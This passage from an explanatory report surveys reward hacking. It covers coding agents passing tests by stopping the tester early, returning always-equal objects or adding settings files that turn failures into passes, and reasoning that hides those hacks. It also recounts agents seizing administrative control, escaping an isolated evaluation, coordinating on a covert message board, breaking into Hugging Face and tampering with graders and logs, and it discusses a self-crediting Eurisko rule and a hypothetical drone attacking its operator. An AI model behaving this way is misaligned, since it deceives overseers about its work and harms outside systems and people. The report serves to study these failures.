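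This decline is hard to interpret, because the gap also includes mistakes that are not reward hacking. A weak model may try to build the whole system and fail, and stronger models make fewer such mistakes. Zhao and colleagues also found that the gap widened with the size of the project, growing at the 90th percentile by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. Letting agents search for longer did not reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

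Other comparisons show no clear relationship between capability and hacking. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found no significant overall trend in hacking rates by release date, although rates fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. For *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text-based games and tested 12 models. Average hacking rates ranged from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won the most games without hacking and Gemma 4 the fewest, yet their hacking rates were almost equal, at 9.5 and 9 per cent. Across all 12 models, the correlation between hacking and winning without hacking is about 0.33, but it drops to about 0.08 if Gemma 4 is excluded.

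Reward hacking is still a problem. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, 57.1 per cent of automated verdicts on the agents' final solutions found reward hacking.

#### Why the results point both ways

A more capable system is better at finding exploits, but it gains less from them when it can earn the reward by doing the task. If an exploit always passes the tests, a model that solves 90 per cent of tasks without the exploit can gain at most 10 percentage points by using it, while one that solves 20 per cent can gain up to 80. Hacking should then be most common on tasks where a model can find the exploit but not the solution.

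Several results fit this account. Roth and colleagues found that most models hacked more as the games became harder. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two small language models that turned to honest solutions during training and later went back to hacking. They went back sooner when the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training step. With easier problems, one of the models never went back. Gabor and colleagues warn that the decline in hacking they saw on a fixed set of problems may mean only that hacking has moved to harder ones.

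This also helps explain why these results differ from those of the traffic task. Greater skill makes hacking unnecessary only if the intended behaviour can earn the highest score. A correct program can pass every test, so a good enough coding model gains nothing by cheating. In the invented merging example, stranding the car scores 28.5, so even a perfect driver would strand it unless merging could keep the average speed above 28.5.

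#### Predicting the sudden change

Recent work suggests that sudden failures may come with a warning sign. In *Countdown-Code*, language models' true reward levelled off or fell at about the point in training when the models began to cheat. But developers often cannot measure the true reward during training.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tried to predict the onset of hacking before training started. They defined it as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks, and measured it in 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. The onset depended on the training plan as well as on how often the model hacked before training. It came sooner when models made more attempts at each problem or worked from easy problems to hard ones, as in curriculum learning.

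Deng and colleagues then fitted a simple statistical model to ten runs of a small language model and used it to predict the onset in a language model about seven times larger. The statistical model's median prediction was off by 11.3 per cent, while estimates from five runs of the larger model were off by 23.5 per cent.

So the timing of a sudden change can be predictable, at least for these loopholes. Predicting it requires a detector that recognises the hack and earlier runs in which it occurred. A traffic designer who had only seen small networks merging cars would have had no examples of stranded cars on which to base a prediction.

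## Civilian systems in use: health care, chatbots and coding agents

The cars stranded on the slip road were in a simulator, where researchers could calculate the true reward and compare it with the proxy. People who run real-world systems usually can't do that, so a bad objective can go unnoticed for a long time if every measure they check has the same flaw.

### A health score that predicted cost

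American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one that affects millions of patients. The algorithm's stated objective was to predict the cost of each patient's care, although it was intended to find the patients who most needed help.

Cost partly reflects health need, because sicker people generally need more treatment, but it also depends on how easily people can get treatment. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, and the algorithm gave them lower scores. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that this disparity cut the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half, and that removing it would have raised the Black share of patients receiving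 extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The researchers found the problem by comparing Black and White patients with the same score. The Black patients had more signs of uncontrolled illness. Comparing predicted with actual costs would not have revealed this, since the predictions could be accurate for both groups.

As a hypothetical example, suppose each chronic condition adds $1,000 a year to the cost of a White patient's care but only $700 to a Black patient's. If the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $7,000, a White patient qualifies with seven conditions but a Black patient needs ten. More data or a better model would not close this gap, because even perfect predictions of cost would produce it. If the algorithm predicted the number of conditions instead, Black and White patients would qualify with the same number.

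The fix is therefore to change the target. When the researchers and the algorithm's developer tried a target that combined health with cost, the bias fell by 84 per cent.

The health algorithm had the wrong objective but did not search through states. The boat in CoastRunners tried many ways of moving until it found one that scored well, whereas the health algorithm made a prediction from each patient's records, took no actions and had no influence on patients' costs. The harm came from using its prediction to decide who needed help. A large state space and a strong optimiser can increase the harm from a bad objective, but a bad objective can affect millions of people without either.

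### A chatbot that flattered its users

Training a chatbot does involve a search. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what its signals are meant to assess, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The stated objective is a weighted combination of these signals, while the intended objective is an assistant that serves its users well. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage flattery.

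On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, to all users. One change was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could endanger users' mental health.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting flattery. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight and user approval has the rest, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If the primary signal's share drops to 60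 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The two answers tie when the share is two-thirds, so a modest change in the weights can reverse which answer training favours, even if the scores on each signal stay the same.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI reported no experiment that separated the effects of these changes. It said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

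OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. The model did well in the standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. But the trial measured success partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to the reward, so a model that had learned to collect approval would do well in both training and the trial. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and went ahead because users in the trial had liked the model.

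OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of the full release, as it monitored early use and feedback. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, which quickly reduced the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback removed the faulty model but did not repair the reward. OpenAI also said it would add tests for flattery and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when user trials look good.

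OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may be a better proxy, since people can come to regret advice they liked at first, but someone who enjoys flattery for a year would also report being satisfied.

### How coding agents pass tests without doing the task

Automatic tests seem to offer a less subjective reward than users' approval. A test runs a program on some input and checks whether it returns the right output. In training, a coding agent might receive 1 point if its program passes every test and 0 otherwise. This takes little enough computing to repeat many thousands of times, and no person has to judge the code. The stated objective is to pass the tests, but the intended one is to write a program that does the job.

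A program can pass its tests without working correctly, partly because tests cover only some of the possible inputs. It can contain a list of the answers for those inputs and be useless for any others. The testing software may also run in the same environment as the program, so the program can interfere with the tests.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied three ways of interfering with software tests. A program can stop the testing software early and make it report success. It can also return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. Or the agent can add a settings file that changes failures to passes in the report.

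They identified these hacks by checking each program with a second, stricter tester, which ran the program separately and compared its answers as text. They counted a program as a hack only if it contained one of the three tricks, passed the ordinary tests and failed the strict ones. This rule produces few false alarms, but it misses programs that simply list the answers.

Hu and colleagues then trained four small language models using the ordinary tests as the reward. When the models' instructions described the tricks, the pass rate on the ordinary tests rose while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Forbidding the tricks delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it. In a second version, the instructions did not mention hacking, but the models had earlier trained on documents about the testing software. All four still learned to hack. When two of the models hacked, their written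 reasoning nearly always hid the hack or presented it as legitimate, so a reviewer reading only the reasoning would have missed most of the hacks.

Hu and colleagues left the loopholes open on purpose, but similar exploits have occurred in a company's own training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package without seeing the original code. It could send inputs to the hidden original and compare the outputs with its own. The agent was meant to write new code that behaved the same way, but it found a flaw in the comparison tool, gained access to the original and copied it into its submission. It received a high reward, so training made such behaviour more likely.

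OpenAI found this case when it reviewed old training runs after the security incident in July 2026. According to its technical report, OpenAI has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but some still get through. OpenAI also says that users often want an agent to find hidden shortcuts, so it is hard to decide during training which shortcuts to punish.

Some training tasks have no legitimate solution. In another case from the technical report, an agent had to publish a post on a test website and set its "updated" time to a particular date and hour, but the website had no control for setting the time. The agent explored the computer, gave itself full administrative control and used it to change the time, and it too received a reward.

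### Measured rates and what they measure

The high cheating rates of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 come from the experiments with contradictory tests, which no honest solution could pass. These rates do not measure how often the models cheat in ordinary programming work, where an honest solution usually exists.

The rates also depend on the kind of cheating available. Roth and colleagues used text games rather than programming tasks, but the games gave models access to files, which coding agents also have. The table shows how often some of the models used each kind of loophole at least once in a series of three games.

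| Model | Read a hidden solution | Exploited a bug | Read the opponent's instructions | Altered the opponent's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 23.6% | 40% | 26.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 had the lowest average rate in the study, but it exploited bugs more than three times as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was by far the most likely to tamper with its opponent. A buyer who tested the two only for bug exploits would rank them in the opposite order from one who tested only for interference with opponents. The bug figures come from only about 25 series of games per model, so small differences between models mean little.

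Roth and colleagues also ran series of ten word games in which the models remembered the earlier games. Models often needed several games to discover the hidden solution, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. A reward-hacking rate measured on single tasks may therefore be too low for a coding agent that works through many tasks in one session.

### Spread to other misconduct and other agents

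In 2025, the Anthropic researcher MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that learn to hack rewards in training can also start to misbehave in other ways. Models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users, although nobody had trained them to do either. Hu and colleagues note that the models in the Anthropic study sometimes gave safe-looking final answers after misaligned reasoning. Developers who checked only the answers could have missed the misalignment.

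Both teams first told their models about the exploits, through instructions or training documents. The results show that such spread is possible, but not how often it would happen in a model that had to discover the exploits itself.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether one agent's hacks could spread to others, which matters because companies increasingly have several agents work on the same code. They showed other agents samples of passing code from two of their small models that had learned to hack, and those agents then wrote programs for different tasks. One source model mostly used the settings file that changes failures into passes, and the other mostly stopped the tests early. The table shows how often some of the receiving agents produced confirmed hacks of their own.

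| Receiving model | Settings-file source, 3 samples | Settings-file source, 10 samples | Early-stop source, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0% |

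The settings file spread more easily than the command to stop the program early, probably because the file looks like an ordinary, reusable part of a testing setup, while the command looks out of place. Most of the weaker models copied almost nothing, perhaps because they could not recognise or reproduce the hacks. GPT-5.5, a strong model, also copied almost nothing, so capable agents do not always adopt the hacks they see.

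In a further experiment, each agent learned from the previous agent's passing code instead of the original source's. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally reduced the share of hacks. On tasks that were hard for the models, hacking often persisted, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the early-stop trick became more common along the chain. Comments justifying the trick also became more frequent and more persuasive.

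A simplified version of Hu and colleagues' mathematical model shows why difficulty matters. Suppose a small share x of the passing programs in circulation are hacks, and each agent sees k programs. An agent that sees one hack copies it with probability θ, and an agent that sees none solves the task honestly with probability u. About kx of the agents see a hack, so about kθx of all attempts become hacks, while about u pass honestly. The share of hacks among passing programs in the next round is then approximately

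(kθ / u) · x.

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, each round multiplies the share of hacks by 0.625 on easy tasks, where u is 0.8, so hacks decline. On hard tasks, where u is 0.2, each round multiplies their share by 2.5 until hacks are no longer rare. The chance of copying is the same in both cases, but hard tasks have fewer honest solutions to dilute the hacks.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments with teams of agents, a coordinating agent sometimes sent more tasks to agents that hacked, because their code passed. Having an agent review the code before delivery reduced the number of hacks, but separate reviewing agents also rejected some genuine solutions.

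### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to attack a piece of software and retrieve a secret text called a flag. The stated objective, as OpenAI's program scored it, was to submit the right flag. The intended objective was to find and use a particular weakness in the software, so that OpenAI could measure the agents' skill. The instructions told the agents to use only that weakness.

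#### What happened and how the companies responded

Many agents could not solve their tasks as intended, and some began looking for other ways to get a passing score. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found flaws in a shared service for downloading software and used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's internal network, using flaws in the company's systems and login details that people had accidentally published. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a few on GPT-5.6 Sol.

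Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its security software uses a language model to sort alerts, and several signals together revealed the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It recognised that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack but did not yet know whose they were.

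OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. A monitoring tool flagged related activity on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. Another alert on 19 July led to the investigation that linked OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

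Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI restricted access to the research model, paused some of its training and began to isolate its test environments more strictly. It now requires automatic monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It is also expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

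#### Did the agents do it for the score?

OpenAI calls cheating on the tasks "a primary driver" of the incident and says the agents were searching for solutions online. An outside investigation supports the claim about cheating but differs somewhat on what the agents were seeking. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

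The investigators used an AI system to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives: 97 sought information about the scoring program or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was learning about the scoring program for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but most of the agents attacked Hugging Face because they expected it to help them get a passing score.

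That expectation was wrong. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without solving it. They had also read the benchmark's research paper and concluded from it that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Breaking into Hugging Face did nothing to improve their scores.

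Working out the flags was therefore an effective reward hack, because it could earn full marks without the skill the evaluation was meant to measure. The agents also tried to alter the scoring program and the records of their own actions, which is tampering with the reward signal. They attacked Hugging Face in a failed attempt to defeat a check that did not exist. That imagined check was closer to OpenAI's real aim than the one OpenAI used, and trying to defeat it led them to do more damage. A stricter grader may likewise make cheating harder without making agents stop trying.

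The score also does not explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could only help other agents. Of the 100 labelled agents, 21 were labelled as wanting to help others or share benefits with them. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes the unauthorised cooperation grew out of this training. Agents also accepted instructions from one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it treated as authorisation. A few others refused to take part.

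The agents' persistence on impossible tasks was another cause. In OpenAI's tests before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks, or about 22 per cent, were not solved by any model. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so on average an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the board. An agent pursuing the score just as strongly would have had less reason to cheat if its task were solvable, and less opportunity if it had less time to reason.

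OpenAI was using the score in this evaluation to measure the models, not to train them, so the score does not explain where the behaviour came from either. In an earlier training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to find hidden files and probe the surrounding systems had become more common, and some had earned rewards. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the evaluation, but has not shown how large the effect was.

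Pursuing the score does not always lead to an attack. OpenAI had run the evaluation without most of the safeguards it uses for customers. After the incident, it measured how often a model in ExploitGym attacked systems outside its task. Using the standing instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's public products could reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100, even though the tasks were the same.

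## Military systems: what the public record shows

After the Hugging Face incident, outside investigators could read the agents' reasoning. Armed forces seldom release anything comparable about their systems. The best-documented military cases come from wargames and simulations, because the rules and scores were published. Most evidence about systems in service comes from press reports. The most famous story of a military AI turning on its own side describes a test that the US Air Force says never took place.

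### Eurisko's fleets

In 1981 a fleet designed by a computer program called Eurisko won a national wargame tournament in the United States, largely by exploiting the rules. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, entered the fleet. In the game, Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of futuristic warships. According to Lenat's *EURISKO*, players set about 50 parameters for each ship, with about 10 values for each parameter, and a fleet can have up to 100 different ships. That makes roughly 10⁵⁰ possible designs for one ship and 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ for a fleet of 100.

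Eurisko started from 20 large ships, close to the fleet that the game's designers had calculated to be the best. It changed the design, simulated a battle between the old and new fleets, and compared the winner with the loser to derive rules of thumb for the next change. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000. The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. The typical opponent brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. After the first exchange of fire, the opponent had 15 ships left and Eurisko had 81. After the fourth, the opponent had 1 ship left and Eurisko had 46.

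Some of the designs made sense only under the game's rules. A crew hit cut a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough, whereas a crew of exactly 99 would have dropped to 10. The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed and very agile ship that ordinary opponents could not hit. If Eurisko's fleet was losing, this ship could hold the front line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle could start again. Lenat pointed this out to the other finalist, who surrendered without fighting.

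The organisers banned repairs for the 1982 tournament and changed other rules, but Eurisko won again with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, reports that the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole involved a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility. According to Johnson, the organisers then told Lenat that they would stop holding the tournament if he entered and won a third time.

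Lenat wanted to win the game, so these fleets did what he intended. He writes that Eurisko found "loopholes rather than genuine naval insights", and that this did not hinder his purpose. Exploiting the same loopholes would have been reward hacking if a navy had used the game to decide which ships to build.

Eurisko also had a lot of help from Lenat, who reviewed its results after about every 12 hours of running time, removing rules he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and the program 40 per cent, although he says the program came up with all the innovative designs. The tournaments are therefore good evidence that a search can find loopholes in a complicated military game, but weaker evidence of what the program would have done alone.

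A less ambiguous failure occurred inside Eurisko. The program gave each of its rules of thumb a worth of up to 1,000, based on how useful the rule had been. One new rule quickly reached 999. Lenat found that when a valuable new conjecture appeared, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was closer to tampering with the reward signal than to exploiting the game, since the rule falsified the records behind its score. The rules could modify Eurisko's code, including any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat moved a small part of the code to a protected level that they could not change.

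### Simulated commanders and their losses

The US Army's artificial commanders, the agents that learned to drive tanks over impassable terrain, provide more recent evidence. That exploit came from an error in the simulator, but Goecks and colleagues also warn that the learned policies will sacrifice their own units for a higher final score, which a human commander might not accept.

*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023) lists the rewards for the StarCraft version of the mission. The agent gains 10 points for each of its units that crosses the riverbed and loses 10 for each that retreats, so moving units back and forth gains little. It also gains 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and loses 10 for each of its own. A unit that crosses and is then destroyed therefore has a net score of zero, and one that also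 destroys an enemy unit has a net score of 10.

In an invented example, ten units cross under either of two plans. A cautious plan destroys two enemies and loses one unit, for a score of 100 + 20 − 10 = 110. An aggressive plan destroys nine and loses seven, for 100 + 90 − 70 = 120. The agent chooses the aggressive plan, even if its commander needs those units for the next battle. If the penalty for losses is doubled, the cautious plan scores 100 and the aggressive plan 50, so the agent chooses the cautious one.

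But the new penalty may not suit other scenarios. Dabholkar and colleagues also use a defensive scenario with the same rewards for kills and losses but none for crossing. With the doubled penalty, destroying two enemies and losing one unit in that scenario would score 20 − 20 = 0, no better than avoiding the enemy. Goecks and colleagues also say that penalties for losses are hard to balance against the other goals.

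Their second simulator, OpSim, has a different trade-off, between losses and speed. It deducts 1 point for each friendly unit destroyed and, at every step, 0.01 points for each kilometre from the goal. An agent that waits 10 kilometres away for 20 steps loses 2 points, the same as for losing two units, so it can score higher by rushing an attack than by delaying to save one unit.

Goecks and colleagues do not report how often their agents sacrificed units. In their StarCraft tests, the trained commander lost fewer units than a human player. Real commanders sometimes accept losses to achieve an objective, so a sacrifice counts as reward hacking only if the reward places a lower value on the units than the commander would.

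### Why broad command tasks are harder to specify

The Army's scenario covers a single attack. RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, assessed the risks of using reinforcement learning at the operational level of command, where decisions affect much larger forces. In *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) were particularly interested in what they call broad applications, in which a large process with many steps leads to a few decisions of great consequence. They reasoned that programs that beat experts at strategy games might give a commander valuable options in time to use them.

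Bunch and colleagues found that several difficulties grow with the breadth of the task. The training data and simulation models get larger, and it becomes harder to define precisely what the system should learn. The system may need more data than the defence department can provide. People are also reluctant to trust unintuitive advice when they cannot see how a system arrived at it, especially if the whole process is too large for them to evaluate. The researchers found many published solutions to individual problems, but none that dealt with all the problems a broad military application would probably have.

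The Army's example shows how hard it is to define a reward. Its reward had only four terms, yet one hypothetical change of plan was enough to make the balance between them matter. A reward for a whole campaign might also have to cover civilian harm, supplies, time and the forces needed later. Because the decisive results would come late and rarely, designers would probably add rewards for partial progress, whose weights they could also get wrong.

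Large scenarios are also a problem for the optimiser. Black and Darken (2024), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, cite an estimate that a chess game can unfold in 10¹²⁰ ways and say that realistic combat simulations are far more complex. They report that learned agents had so far struggled to generalise to larger scenarios. They proposed dividing a force into groups of three to five units, with a manager agent for each group and a commander agent above the managers. Black (2024) reports in *Mastering the Digital Art of War* that this hierarchy did not improve performance in initial tests.

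An agent that cannot yet fight a large battle well is less likely to find a subtle flaw in its reward. The lack of reported exploits in large wargames up to 2024 is therefore weak evidence of what stronger agents would do with the same rewards.

Bunch and colleagues advise the department to begin with narrow systems for smaller problems, which carry less risk and can help train broader ones later. They also want it to establish where reinforcement learning has an advantage over existing technology. But a narrow task can still be hard to check. Designing a fleet for one game is a narrow task, yet the game's rules ran to more than a hundred pages, and the people who wrote them missed loopholes two years in a row. The advice is most useful for work that people already do themselves, because they can tell whether a result is good.

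### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was…* reproduces the society's account of the talk. Hamilton described a simulated drone trained to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes forbade a strike. "It killed the operator," Hamilton said. He said that when the trainers deducted points for this, the drone destroyed the communications tower the operator used to control it.

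The story spread quickly, and on 2 June the society published a correction. Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run such an experiment and would not need to run one to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, denied that the service had conducted any such simulation.

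Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence that the events took place as Hamilton first described them, though it could not verify every simulation that the Air Force or its partners had run. The War Zone noted that Air Force headquarters might not know about an obscure test at one base. This leaves a small doubt about the denial, but Hamilton's story is still not evidence that a drone attacked its operator. The public record contains no case of a military drone behaving this way, even in simulation.

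#### Does the logic work?

The story is a thought experiment, but it can still be checked with arithmetic. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each and the operator vetoes three strikes. A drone that obeys earns 70 points, and one that destroys all ten sites earns 100. The table compares three possible rewards, assuming that any attack on the operator or the tower comes before the first strike.

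| Reward | Obey the vetoes | Kill the operator, then hit all ten sites | Destroy the tower, then hit all ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per site | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 per site, minus 50 for killing the operator | 70 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 per authorised strike | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty of 50 protects the operator in this case, but the obvious way to avoid it is to attack the tower instead. Whether the penalty is large enough also depends on the size of the mission. With 100 sites and 30 vetoes, obeying earns 700 points and killing the operator earns 1,000 − 50 = 950, so the penalty is too small to protect the operator.

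The story also requires a control system that blocks the drone's weapons when the operator vetoes a strike but lets it fire when the operator doesn't respond. If the drone can fire despite a veto, it can ignore the operator and collect 100 points without attacking anyone on its own side. If its weapons stay locked until the operator approves a strike, killing the operator leaves it unable to fire.

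If the drone scores points only for authorised strikes, it gains nothing by getting rid of the operator, because it needs the operator's approval to score. But a drone that makes the seven authorised strikes and also hits the three forbidden sites still scores 70, the same as one that obeys, so it has no incentive to hold fire. A drone that could make the forbidden sites look more threatening to the operator might also gain up to 30 points, because each additional approval is worth 10. The War Zone asked why the designers in the story would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have made such attacks impossible.

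Training could produce this behaviour only if the simulator also included an operator and a tower that the drone could destroy, and if destroying either one stopped the vetoes. The simulator in the AlphaDogfight Trials, for example, had no operator to attack. Hamilton's story is a sound warning about a badly designed reward and control system, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to build one.

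### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, an air strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The Pentagon has investigated the strike on the Iranian primary school, but the public knows of its findings only through officials who spoke to the press. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US reports, lists the causes as flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. US intelligence had identified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but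 recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

The AI was the Maven Smart System, a battlefield intelligence platform made by Palantir. Some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

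None of this shows that Maven hacked a reward. No public finding identifies a numerical objective that Maven maximised. The reported failures concern the system's data and how much people trusted its output. Even a system with a perfect objective could recommend a school as a target if its database listed the building as a military site, and changing the objective would not have added the analysts' warning to that database.

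What the staff expected of Maven differed from what Palantir says it was responsible for. This resembles the gap between an intended and a stated objective, but it was a misunderstanding between people about who would check the data. Petraeus's point about the human decision does not settle whether the system was badly specified, since a person can approve a recommendation from such a system.

The classification could change if investigators found that a system had been trained to nominate as many targets as possible, with no penalty for using old intelligence. Outdated entries would then have raised its score, and recommending a former military site could have been reward hacking. Nobody has published evidence of such an objective in this case.

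### What secrecy leaves unknown

To identify reward hacking, an outsider needs to know what objective a system pursued, what it did and whether its designers wanted the result. The result of the school strike in Minab, Iran, is public, but the system's objective and the records of its recommendations are not. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report, notes that an independent investigation began in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but that its results had not been released. In late October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, and AI's role was unresolved.

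Less sensitive work can be just as hard to assess. For example, outsiders could not compare how the X-62A's agents performed in the air with their results in simulation, because they did not know who won the dogfights.

Secrecy also affects which cases become known. Researchers can describe a loophole in StarCraft or Traveller in detail, but describing a similar fault in a weapon or targeting system might reveal a weakness to an enemy. The published cases therefore show that optimisers can exploit military rules and simulators, but not how often this happens in service.

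Suppose that 20 military systems in service had exploited a faulty objective, and that each case independently had a 5 per cent chance of becoming public. The probability that none would become public is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The absence of a confirmed case is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred, although it gives no reason to suspect any particular system.

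## Writing the objective: weights, limits and ordered rules

Unlike armed forces, researchers who train self-driving cars often publish their reward functions, so outsiders can look for faults in them. Most of these functions are weighted sums. The designer lists what matters, such as progress, comfort and collisions, gives each item a weight and adds up the results. A high enough score on one item can then offset almost any penalty on another. Designers can instead set limits, rank rules by priority, or add a separate layer that blocks dangerous actions.

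One incident is a useful test of all these methods. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a scooter rider in a bike lane who suddenly fell into the road in front of a driverless Waymo car. The car swerved left and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. It could not both avoid the rider and stay in its lane, so its software needed a way to choose between them.

### An audit of driving rewards

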